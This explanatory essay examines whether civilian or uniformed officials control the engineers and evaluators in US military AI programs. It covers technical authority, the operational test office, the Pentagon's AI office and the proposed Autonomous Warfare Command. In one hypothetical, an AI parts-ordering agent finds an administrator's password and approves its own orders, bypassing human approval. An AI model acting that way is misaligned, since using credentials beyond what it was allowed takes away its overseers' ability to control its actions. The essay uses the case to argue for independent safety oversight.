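# Civilian or Uniformed Authority over Technical Staff in Military AI Programs

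## What does it mean to control the technical staff?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, plan, defend networks and operate some weapons. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration also calls the Department of War) has put billions of dollars into such systems. The Pentagon builds some of them itself and buys or adapts others from private companies. Either way, it depends on technical staff, meaning the engineers, scientists and evaluators who build, test or assess a system, whoever employs them. All of them answer to an employer, and they are often the only people who can tell that a system is dangerous.

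The choice between civilian and uniformed authority over AI staff is about who assigns an engineer's work, rates it and can take her off the job. That person may be a serving officer or a civilian, either a political appointee or a career official. Even a serving officer eventually answers to a civilian, because American law puts the President in command of the armed forces, followed by the Secretary of Defense, who is a civilian. Below the Secretary, the chain of command, the sequence of superiors through which military orders pass, runs through officers.

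Weapons programs also have a hierarchy for buying things. The program manager, who may be an officer or a civil servant, is at its base and has to deliver a system on time and within budget. Whether the people looking for dangers should answer to the program manager is a separate question from whether their boss should be a military officer, but people arguing about "military control" of AI often confuse the two.

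### Who the technical staff are

The Pentagon cannot say whom all its AI specialists report to because it has no full list of them. GAO found in 2023 that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had defined AI work roles but had not entered them in its personnel databases, and it had not assigned anyone to finish the work. It later estimated that it would finish by the end of March 2027. As of September 2025, GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open, one of them partly addressed. Incomplete records can make the department appear to have fewer AI experts than it does. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used interviews with 31 experts and civilian personnel data to argue that the department already had a cadre of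 AI experts it was failing to use.

Officers and enlisted specialists belong to a military service, which recruits them, trains them and moves them between posts every few years. A commander directs their work and writes the evaluations that promotion boards read. The commander can quickly relieve an officer of a post, but expelling someone from the service usually takes formal proceedings. Officers and enlisted specialists commit a crime if they disobey a lawful order, and they cannot simply resign when they disagree.

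An agency hires civil servants, and a supervisor, who may well be an officer, assigns and rates their work. A civil servant may also supervise officers' daily work, but without holding military command over them. Civil servants usually advance by moving into a higher-graded job, and they can resign. Dismissing one generally requires notice and stated grounds, and their legal protections differ from an officer's. An agency can also lose civilians without dismissing anyone for cause. In 2025 the Pentagon shrank its civilian workforce partly through deferred resignation and early retirement, according to *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts.

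Contractors' staff work for a firm that hires, pays, promotes and fires them. The government directs their work through the contract and ordinarily may not supervise them as if they were its own employees, though it can press the firm to take someone off the work. Some contractors are federally funded research centers, which are nonprofit or university-run bodies with a long-term government sponsor. One of them, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, supplies analysis to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) explains that federal policy reserves "inherently governmental" functions for government personnel, including commanding troops and directing federal employees. Section 1706 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, also sets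 a goal that government personnel fill certain key posts in each major program. A contractor can therefore supply the analysis behind a decision that an official has to make.

The Pentagon has the least control over employees of AI companies. They train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, mostly for customers outside defense. Company managers hire, direct, promote and remove them, and the Pentagon is one buyer among many. It can require testing and access in a contract, or buy from another company, but it cannot order a company researcher to keep investigating a fault, and it may never learn that a manager told her to stop.

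### Why their knowledge matters for safety

Safety-critical expertise is the knowledge needed to judge whether a system could cause serious unintended harm. Every dangerous machine requires some, but with AI much of it comes from testing and observing the system, because a model's behavior results from training on data and engineers cannot determine it from a design drawing.

Suppose an evaluator is testing a model that marks military vehicles in drone images. The model easily passes on the agreed test images, which come from a desert in clear weather. When she tries some images with snow on the ground, it marks school buses as missile launchers. The passing score is still accurate for deserts, but an official who sees only the score has no reason to worry about sending the system to a cold country. The evaluator does, because she knows the test set had no images with snow.

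Now suppose an engineer looks after an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, and this one orders spare parts. It is permitted to read the inventory and draft orders, which a human then approves. The engineer sees in the logs that the agent has found an administrator's password in a shared file and has been approving its own orders. The orders were all sensible, and the mechanics are very happy with them. But the engineer is worried because the limits on the agent did not hold, and next time it might be connected to something more dangerous than a parts catalog.

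In both cases, the warning comes before anyone has been hurt, acting on it would mean delay, and the superior cannot check it without asking another specialist. A manager who can reassign the evaluator before she writes up the snow pictures has a good deal of control over whether anyone else hears about them.

### Four powers that go under the name of control

Daily orders come through a staff member's reporting line, which leads to the superior who directs and evaluates her and can remove her. That superior decides whether the evaluator gets another week with the snow pictures. Current law concentrates this power in the portfolio acquisition executive, an official in charge of a group of related programs. Under section 1732 of title 10, program managers normally report to this executive, who also has authority over the portfolio's assigned engineers and developmental testers. The testers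 look for faults while the design can still change. The statute bars dual reporting for the assigned staff unless the secretary concerned authorizes it in writing.

Someone other than the program manager may hold technical authority, which is the power to set technical requirements and refuse exceptions to them. For the parts-ordering agent, the holder might require that no agent be able to access credentials outside an approved list, and the program manager could not waive that rule alone to meet a deadline. The US Navy gives this power to specialists it calls technical warrant holders. NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding and engineering command, describes a warrant holder as "independent of programmatic authority" but also as a supporter of program managers who must give them technically feasible options. *Technical Authority*, a paper about a Navy submarine program, describes the purpose as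 protecting engineering calculations and decisions from the influence of money and schedule.

Judging whether the finished system is fit to use is a separate task, since a system can meet every written requirement and still fail in the field. An independent assessor does this work, meaning a person or office that does not report to those who build the system. The Pentagon's main example is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees trials of weapons under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Under section 139 of title 10, the President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The director can take views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The director and staff are independent of all officials responsible for acquisition, and by law they may only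 advise on developmental testing, so that they do not later evaluate their own work.

Deciding to use a system despite a warning can be reasonable. A commander whose troops are under fire may prefer a flawed drone detector to none, and an evaluator who could forbid that would be making a military decision. Under Pentagon safety practice, hazards are ranked by risk, and each rank is assigned to an official who may accept it. Conference slides from NDIA (2014), a defense industry association, quote a November 2013 instruction under which the program manager could accept medium and low risks. Serious risks went to the program executive officer, who oversaw several programs, and high risks to the acquisition executive above. The military's system-safety standard, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, also requires a user representative to concur formally before anyone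 accepts a serious or high risk.

Under that ranking, a hazard's label determines who decides whether to accept it. The program manager can accept the snow failure if the evaluator classes it as medium, but if she classes it as serious, someone else must decide and the users must agree. A program manager who also writes her performance review has some influence over which label she chooses, even if nobody suppresses a report.

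### Civilian or uniformed, inside or outside

The superior's status and the position of the safety staff vary independently, which gives four arrangements.

| | Safety staff inside the program manager's reporting line | Safety staff outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian superior** | A tester who works for a civil servant managing the program | An analyst who works for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
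| **Uniformed superior** | An engineer who works for a colonel managing the program | A Navy technical warrant holder in a command headed by an admiral |

The rows describe the superior. The staff member may be of any kind, and many warrant holders are civil servants. The Navy's case runs against the usual association of civilians with independence, because an engineer who wanted protection from schedule pressure would have found it under an admiral. A NAVSEA chart shows separate technical and program chains. The program chain leads up to a civilian assistant secretary, while the warrant holders work within an admiral's command.

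Company employees do not fit the table well because their reporting line ends with a chief executive. The distinction between its columns still applies to them, because a company's safety researchers may or may not report to the manager who has to ship the model.

### Why a civilian superior is not enough

A program manager answers for cost and schedule, and a technical warning threatens both. Replacing a colonel with a civil servant changes the manager's career rules and legal position, but not the job or the temptation to dismiss warnings. NASA is a civilian agency and still set up a separate technical authority, which suggests that civilian management is not enough to protect engineering judgment. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the engineer who holds this authority gets her funding from outside the project, and the center's engineering management signs her performance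 appraisal. She also sits on the project's review boards, so she still takes part in its reviews.

The Pentagon's civilian leadership has recently been moving the other way. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, aligns technical authority with the portfolio executives so that they can "ensure all staff adequately prioritize rapid delivery". It also calls for technical experts to help reduce the amount of testing that certification requires. The case for this is serious. The strategy attributes delays and cost overruns to too many warrant holders without sufficient expertise, and delaying a weapon can also lead to deaths. The change may also improve accountability, because if one person must deliver and another can refuse, each can blame the other. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, reports that Secretary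 Pete Hegseth wants each portfolio executive to be the "single accountable official" and that an Air Force general praised the resulting "unity of command". Even supporters who helped shape the reforms wrote, in *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, that moving technical authorities under these executives means overcoming "decades of cultural norms".

Accountability of this kind works best on failures that show up quickly. A missed delivery date is visible at once, but the snow failure may not appear until a unit deploys somewhere cold, perhaps after the responsible manager has moved on. The Department of War admits in its strategy that program leaders have often not stayed as long as its policies require, and it proposes longer terms. Longer terms would help with hazards that surface within a few years, but they would do little about a hazard that nobody wrote down.

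Placing safety staff outside the program manager's chain of command does not settle who controls them either, because they still answer to someone. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth, a civilian, ordered cuts to the operational test office, whose independence the law spells out most fully. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that went beyond what the law required and slowed the fielding of weapons. The office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The order left 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*,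 former defense officials said the cuts might speed up fielding, at the risk of losing independent oversight.

A year later GAO examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list. Staff said they had taken on more programs than before, programs in fields they did not know, or both. A work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Much of this evidence comes from interviews with the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office, and they described a higher risk of undocumented shortcomings rather than a particular weapon that failed. The director kept every legal guarantee of independence throughout, including the right to go directly to the Secretary, but the office lost people who knew enough about a given weapon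 to have something to report.

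## Who controls the AI staff in the Pentagon today?

Civilians have run the Pentagon's AI office since 2022. Its current head, Cameron Stanley, reports to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also a civilian. But most of the engineers who build military AI work for the services and the defense agencies, not for Stanley. His office gives them policy, training and tools, and runs a few large programs itself. Hegseth plans to put a four-star officer in charge of a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons, which could bring many of the technical staff under uniformed authority by late 2027.

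### How the AI office moved

| When | Office | Head (leaving out acting heads) | Status | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to early 2021 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, then Lt. Gen. Michael Groen | Officers | Chief Information Officer |
| 2021 to 2022 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Groen | Officer | Deputy Secretary |
| 2022 to August 2025 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Craig Martell, Radha Iyengar Plumb, Douglas Matty | Civilians | Deputy Secretary |
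| From August 2025 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Matty | Civilian | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Since January 2026 | The same office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office later in the year | Cameron Stanley | Civilian | The same Under Secretary, who now leads the department's other innovation offices too |

The department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 under its Chief Information Officer, the civilian in charge of its networks and computers. Shanahan, the Air Force general who led the center, had earlier led Maven, a project that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center had to develop AI for operational use and coordinate the department's AI projects costing more than $15 million a year.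 Coordinating those projects gave the center much less power than running them would have. An engineer on a $20 million Air Force project, for example, still had an Air Force boss, who could write her evaluations without Shanahan's agreement.

In the defense act for fiscal 2021, Congress moved the center up a level, directly under the Deputy Secretary, the civilian who runs the department day to day. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, ordered the creation of a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO. It replaced the center in 2022 and also reported directly to her. Generals no longer led the office. Martell, its first permanent head, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft. The CDAO had broader responsibilities than the center, including AI strategy and policy for the whole department, but the services kept their own engineers.

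On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg stopped supervising the office directly and put it under Michael. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of his memo, Feinberg argued that putting one official in charge of AI strategy, development and implementation would connect research and engineering more closely with use in the field and deliver new capabilities sooner. CDAO (2025) described the move as a way to speed up AI adoption across the department and carry out the White House's AI Action Plan.

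Shanahan, by then retired, thought it would do the opposite. When an organization loses its direct line to the secretary or deputy, he said, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, also called the move a demotion. Plumb had headed the office until January 2025, and Michael Horowitz had worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon. They argued that placing AI in the research organization would signal to the military that AI was not ready for use. They also said the office's work would now have to go through the ordinary, slow administrative and budget process. Pentagon officials had promised that the change would add no review layers.

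The critics' best example was a program to connect data and commanders across the services. They wrote that under the AI office it reached a minimum working version in eighteen months and went into use worldwide six months later. This is decent evidence that the office could move quickly while it reported to the deputy secretary, though one success does not prove that the reporting line was the reason, and Plumb was defending an office she used to run. The critics also had a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. It had once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly felt that this "impeded its influence". Congress then required its director to report directly to the Secretary.

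Both sides were arguing about speed, and nobody in this exchange objected to having a civilian in charge. But the move also affects how concerns about a dangerous system are handled. Before August 2025, the head of the AI office could take them directly to the deputy secretary. Now they go first to Michael, whose job is to get AI into use quickly. This may make little practical difference, since Feinberg also wanted fast adoption.

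Hegseth expanded Michael's responsibilities in January 2026 by putting him in charge of what the department calls its innovation ecosystem. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* lists the organizations under him, including the AI office, the research agency DARPA, the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the department's test ranges and facilities, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which the overhaul aligned "operationally" under Michael despite Congress's earlier instruction. So the same civilian oversees people who need to deliver AI quickly and people who maintain the means of testing it. The department argues that the overhaul gives companies one clear point of entry and gets new technology to troops sooner. Stanley became head of the AI office in the same overhaul.

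The department most recently changed the office's name, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. The order did not change law or regulations, and Stanley said that the office's programs and partnerships would continue without interruption. But *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the redesigned website named only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had listed other officials, and Pentagon spokespeople declined to supply an updated organizational chart.

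This matters most for Maven, which has grown from the drone-footage project into the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and command. Palantir, a software company, builds the Maven Smart System, and the AI office manages it. In August 2026 the Pentagon appointed an Army officer, Col. Molly Solsbury, as program director, which put a uniformed program manager inside a civilian office. By late November, an anonymous source told Vincent, she no longer held the job and several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running the program. One anonymous source is weak evidence that the post was vacant, and the department may know who is in charge. But an Army analyst who finds Maven mislabeling things, or a member of Congress who hears about it, could not find out from the website whom to call.

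### Three people for responsible AI

The AI office has a small safety group called the Responsible AI Division, named after the department's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for the division, including one for an AI ethicist. The division had filled three of them as of February 2026, according to a GAO review published on October 14 and covered by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials in the AI office told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured after its move under Michael.

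Even ten people could not inspect every use of AI in the department, which had reported 378 by February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that officials thought the real number was probably higher. The division mostly supports other people's work. GAO explains that under a 2022 plan, the AI office provides guidance on responsible AI, and the services and agencies carry it out with their own staff. The plan set out 64 lines of effort, 29 of which were still incomplete in April 2026.

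From June to August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects ranged from target recognition to AI agents. Six of the ten officials who answered had identified risks in using their system in operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

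Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes some ordinary difficulties. A Marine Corps respondent said that the responsible-AI tools did not exist on classified networks, and an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Nine of the ten organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. The survey's ten chosen projects cannot represent hundreds, however, and some were at an early stage. Officials were also describing their own work.

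A working council is supposed to help these organizations share information. It has existed since May 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. AI office officials told GAO that other work, including guidance for generative AI, had taken priority. Officials from four organizations said that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council still had no charter setting out how often it should meet.

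The 2025 reorganization is unlikely to have caused the gap in council meetings, because the council stopped meeting while the office still reported to the deputy secretary and started again in the month of the move. The reorganization is more clearly connected to the vacancies, because officials cited it as a reason for leaving posts empty. But the published figures give the staffing at only one date, so the division may have been short of people before the move.

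The division's assignment may be a bigger problem than its size. AI office officials told GAO that its task was to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also reducing policy and regulatory barriers. These aims can be compatible, because commanders have good reason to use a system more readily once someone competent has tested it, as the department has argued since 2022. But when testing finds a serious fault, the same small group has to decide which aim comes first, and it reports to the official responsible for spreading AI through the department.

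The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth instructed the department to understand it as using models without company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The instruction was part of a dispute with AI companies, but it also gave the division's name a second meaning that has little to do with testing. In a speech the same month, quoted by NPR, Hegseth said the national security risks of moving too slowly outweighed the effects of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose aims do not quite match what its users intend. The department's responsible AI principles came in a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that a memo does not have the standing of a department instruction.

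GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address the division's need for staff. It also suggested that Congress consider requiring the department to act on older GAO recommendations about AI collaboration and the AI workforce. The department agreed with both new recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither as of October 22.

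### Decisions that several officials share

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous functions. Its strictest rules apply to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. For most of these weapons, the January 2023 edition requires approval from three senior officials, rather than a single office, before formal development begins, and again from three before the weapons are fielded.

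The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, take part in both reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before development and one before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second, so two civilians and one officer must agree each time. Michael, the research and engineering chief, leads AI development for the department and also helps judge at the first review whether a particular weapon should go ahead. The acquisition chief has a similar interest in seeing weapons delivered. The policy chief has the least stake in delivery, but probably also has the fewest technical staff who can question a test report.

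The directive exempts some categories of weapons from the senior review, such as certain human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 defense act contains a provision on autonomous weapons waivers, which the Institute for Law & AI counts among the act's notable measures for AI governance. The review does not cover software that only advises people. If Maven marked a school bus as a missile launcher and a human then ordered the strike, the three senior officials who conduct the review would not have been required to check how well Maven tells the two apart.

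The reviewers also depend largely on the program and the testers for their information. Before fielding, they must be satisfied that testing has shown the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions. If an evaluator's snow pictures never got into the file, the evaluator has no seat at the meeting to bring them up. Still, requiring three signatures makes it harder for one impatient official to push a weapon through, and the vice chairman represents the people who will use it.

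In section 1535 of the same act, Congress required the secretary to establish another shared body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by April 1, 2026. Its subject is AI much more capable than what the military has now, including artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are co-chairs in the compromise text agreed by House and Senate negotiators. The members include the second-ranking officers of the services and several under secretaries, among them Michael.

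The committee has about as many civilians as officers, but all of the members named in that account are very senior, and most of them run organizations that want AI. The engineers and evaluators who know how a system has behaved recently would have to reach the committee through those same organizations. A legal mandate doesn't guarantee much activity either, since the working council on responsible AI also had official standing and went more than half a year without meeting.

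### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The largest proposed shift toward uniformed authority is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. It would be a functional combatant command, a headquarters that handles one kind of operation for all the services, as Cyber Command does for computer networks. A four-star general or admiral would lead it, and Hegseth wants it in place by October 1, 2027. It would also have "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A service recruits, trains and equips people, and a combatant command normally just uses them, so a command with both kinds of power could buy an AI system and fight with it.

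Special Operations Command already works roughly like this, and by law a civilian assistant secretary oversees how it organizes, trains and equips its forces. Hegseth's announcement, as Vincent reported it, included no comparable civilian post for the new command. Combatant commanders report to the Secretary, so without such a post the commander's nearest civilian superior would be Hegseth, who has many other responsibilities.

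A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its chief executive, Owen West, is a civilian and former Marine who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a serving Navy SEAL who is enlisted, not an officer. Both report directly to Hegseth, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In the memo, dated November 30, they set January 7, 2027 as the deadline for nominating the first permanent commander.

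Hegseth spoke of "warfighters and engineers and entrepreneurs" learning and adapting together, but he did not say who would supervise the engineers, and the reported plans do not assign the testers to anyone. The best indication of where both groups would be placed is the office of the single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, which Hegseth created in the summer of 2026. The manager took over a large part of the services' drone work and was to report to Feinberg, according to an internal memo reported by Breaking Defense (2026). The portfolio includes the software for autonomy, AI and swarming, according to DefenseScoop. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) reports that West and Strasiser now direct that office as well.

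The portfolio manager for unmanned systems has unusually broad powers. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* requires the services to follow the manager's program direction on buying and funding these systems, to the extent the law allows. The manager also holds technical authority, with the power to set and enforce common technical standards. The Navy assigns program direction and technical authority to different officials.

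This power over standards is less alarming than it sounds if the standards are mostly about compatibility, and the memo does emphasize that drones and software from different makers must work together. One office can reasonably decide that every drone should use the same control software. But if the same power extended to limits on what the software may do, a program manager could rewrite any limit they found inconvenient. That risk would be the same with a civilian or a uniformed manager. Two earlier portfolio managers of this kind were generals, one for the Golden Dome missile defense project and one for major Air Force programs, while the drone program has a civilian and an enlisted sailor at the top. Concentrating authority can evidently help a program in trouble. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*, Air Force officials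 credited their service's arrangement with helping to stabilize the Sentinel nuclear missile program after its costs ran over.

In an October letter, summarized in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West and Strasiser also promised to judge the effort by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution that can be produced at scale. By that measure, an extra month of testing makes the effort look worse. West and Strasiser also want to move buying decisions and money down to frontline units. There is a good argument for this, since the soldiers who will stand next to a drone have every reason to care whether it works. But a frontline unit is unlikely to have its own evaluators, and it will see only the conditions it is fighting in.

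Some of the staff may stay where they are. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up a component command under the new headquarters. *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that the Army had already created an autonomy command by early October. An Army engineer could then stay in her job under her Army supervisor while the new command set her priorities. The services are also creating military career fields for robotics, which could over time replace some civilian specialists with uniformed ones.

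### What Congress may change

Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The natural place for it is the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027, which was still unfinished at the beginning of December 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9. The committee's summary describes the bill as permitting a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command", so senators proposed the command before Hegseth announced his own plan. *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that Hegseth's order creating the drone portfolio manager came about three weeks after the committee acted, and raises the possibility that he meant the order as a substitute for the command.

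A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee addresses different parts of the problem, with sections on a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, rapid deployment of AI models, and updates to the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The reporting program could matter a good deal to the engineer who finds an agent approving its own orders, if it let her report the fault to someone other than the project's manager. The proposed policy update suggests that lawmakers considered the rules for autonomous weapons out of date.

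Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposes writing into law that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the department's coordination of AI. If enacted, it would give a civilian-led office a firmer claim to that work, but the services' engineers would still not be its employees.

Hegseth may not wait for legislation. In their November memo, West and Strasiser set a December 31 deadline for conferring with Congress about the command's buying powers and service-like authorities. If no legislation comes, they wrote, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." He could then decide by memorandum who supervises the new command's testers, as Feinberg decided the AI office's place in the Pentagon in 2025.

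## What do theories of civilian control say about technical experts?

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how elected civilians can control armed forces that know far more about war than they do. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the basic problem as a balance between having a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and keeping it subordinate enough to do only what they authorize.

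Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, was writing about generals. Someone running an AI program has a smaller version of the same problem, because he needs evaluators who understand the system better than he does and has to rely on what they tell him. He could make the evaluator with the snow pictures perfectly obedient by letting her run only approved tests, but then nobody would find out about the school buses.

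### Huntington's bargain with officers

Samuel Huntington gave the most influential answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that civilians should let officers run military affairs and that officers should stay out of politics in return, an arrangement he called objective control. *Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, reproduces his later summary of it, in which officers are highly professional and know the limits of their competence. They obey the political leaders who make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy, and those leaders accept that the military has an area of its own. As a result, officers and politicians meddle less in each other's affairs.

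Huntington disliked the alternative, subjective control, in which civilians increase their authority over the military and impose their values and directives on it. English (2002) explains in *Professionalism and the Military* that Huntington feared this would make armed forces worse at their job.

Objective control depends on a clear line between political and military questions, and an AI evaluator's work does not fall on either side of it. Whether a model mistakes buses for missile launchers is not a political question, but answering it doesn't take an officer's training either. According to English, Huntington counted only the officers who manage violence as true military professionals, while doctors, dentists, lawyers and pharmacists belonged to the officer corps in an administrative capacity. A uniformed AI evaluator would presumably belong in that same capacity, and a civil servant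 would not belong to the corps at all.

Huntington's bargain gives autonomy to commanders. If civilians decide that a targeting model is a military matter and leave it to the officers, the model's evaluator works for an officer whose decisions civilians have agreed not to interfere in. She has no claim to autonomy of her own and no obvious way to bypass him.

Even an honest exchange can go wrong under objective control. Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, argues that Huntington's model makes advice transactional, with civilians stating their goals and officers replying with military options. Her example is General Stanley McChrystal, who pressed for more troops during a 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. Ten years later he said that the war had been the civilians' responsibility, but that as a "technician" he had needed the troops to reach his objectives. An evaluator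 who thinks of herself as a technician in this sense might supply the desert test score because the official requested it, and consider where the army might go next to be someone else's responsibility.

One could revise Huntington's theory to let evaluators decide how to test a system and what the results mean, while others decide whether to use it. The Navy's technical warrant holders have similar authority and can also refuse exceptions to technical standards. But Huntington's theory assumes a mature profession whose members hold each other to a standard. AI evaluation lacks medicine's licensing and long-settled methods, so an official may struggle to tell whether a confident evaluator is competent.

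*Agency Theory* also points out that relying on professionalism is circular. If a professional officer is by definition one who submits to civilian authority, saying that professionalism produces submission explains little. The hope that a truly professional evaluator will always speak up has the same problem.

The historical record does not strongly support objective control. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver found that American civilians habitually intruded into military affairs during the Cold War, which the United States nevertheless won. In *Civilian Rumsfeld* (2003), Owens summarizes this by saying that Huntington's subjective control prevailed in practice. Research on Latin America cited by English found that civilian governments tended to be supreme until the armed forces professionalized and became capable of taking over.

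Feaver also doubts that anyone can draw Huntington's line permanently. In *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015), he wrote that new military technologies "make hash out of" the old distinctions and that civilian leaders decide where the line goes in each case. On this view, civilians decide whether testing AI is officers' business, and they can change their minds.

### Janowitz and the military technologist

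The sociologist Morris Janowitz replied to Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought that war and peace were getting harder to tell apart and that armies were becoming more like police forces. He therefore believed officers needed to understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they served. He wanted civilians and officers to make decisions together, and he worried that an isolated military would develop its own interests.

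Janowitz gave technical experts a larger place in the military profession than Huntington did. He described three types of officer: the heroic leader, the military manager and the military technologist. *Military Profession Professional Mastery and Military Thinking* quotes his view that the military needs a balance of the three, which varies at each level of the hierarchy. A uniformed AI evaluator would be a technologist and a full member of the profession. The three types do not include a civilian evaluator, though joint decision-making might at least include her in the discussion.

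However, shared values are a weak safeguard in this case. The program manager and the evaluator may both badly want the soldiers to come home and still disagree about whether the snow pictures are worth a two-week delay. Janowitz's balance between managers and technologists does not determine who gives way, and in practice it will often be the person whose performance the other reviews. Feaver made a similar criticism of Janowitz. He thought Janowitz had no real alternative to Huntington on how civilians control the military from day to day, since both relied on officers' professionalism.

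### Working, shirking and getting caught

Feaver's own answer, agency theory, relies much less on good character. He adapted it from a standard model in economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, gives a job to an agent, such as an employee, who may have different aims and usually knows more about the work. In Feaver's version, civilians are the principal and the military is the agent.

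An agent who diligently does what the principal wants is "working", and one who does anything else is "shirking". So a general who spends eighteen hours a day on a plan the President has rejected is shirking, as is one who exaggerates the cost of an operation he would rather avoid. Whether the agent works or shirks depends on how far his aims differ from the principal's, how likely he is to be caught, and whether he expects to be punished if he is.

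*Agency Theory* sets out more and less intrusive ways for civilians to monitor the military. They can select officers whose aims are close to their own, or reward good behavior with looser oversight. They can rely on "fire alarms", meaning outsiders such as journalists and think tanks who have their own reasons to watch the military. They can use "police patrols", such as audits, inspections and mandatory reports. They can also delegate less authority at the start, or take it back later. Punishments include closer monitoring, budget cuts, forced retirement, prosecution under military law and private rebukes.

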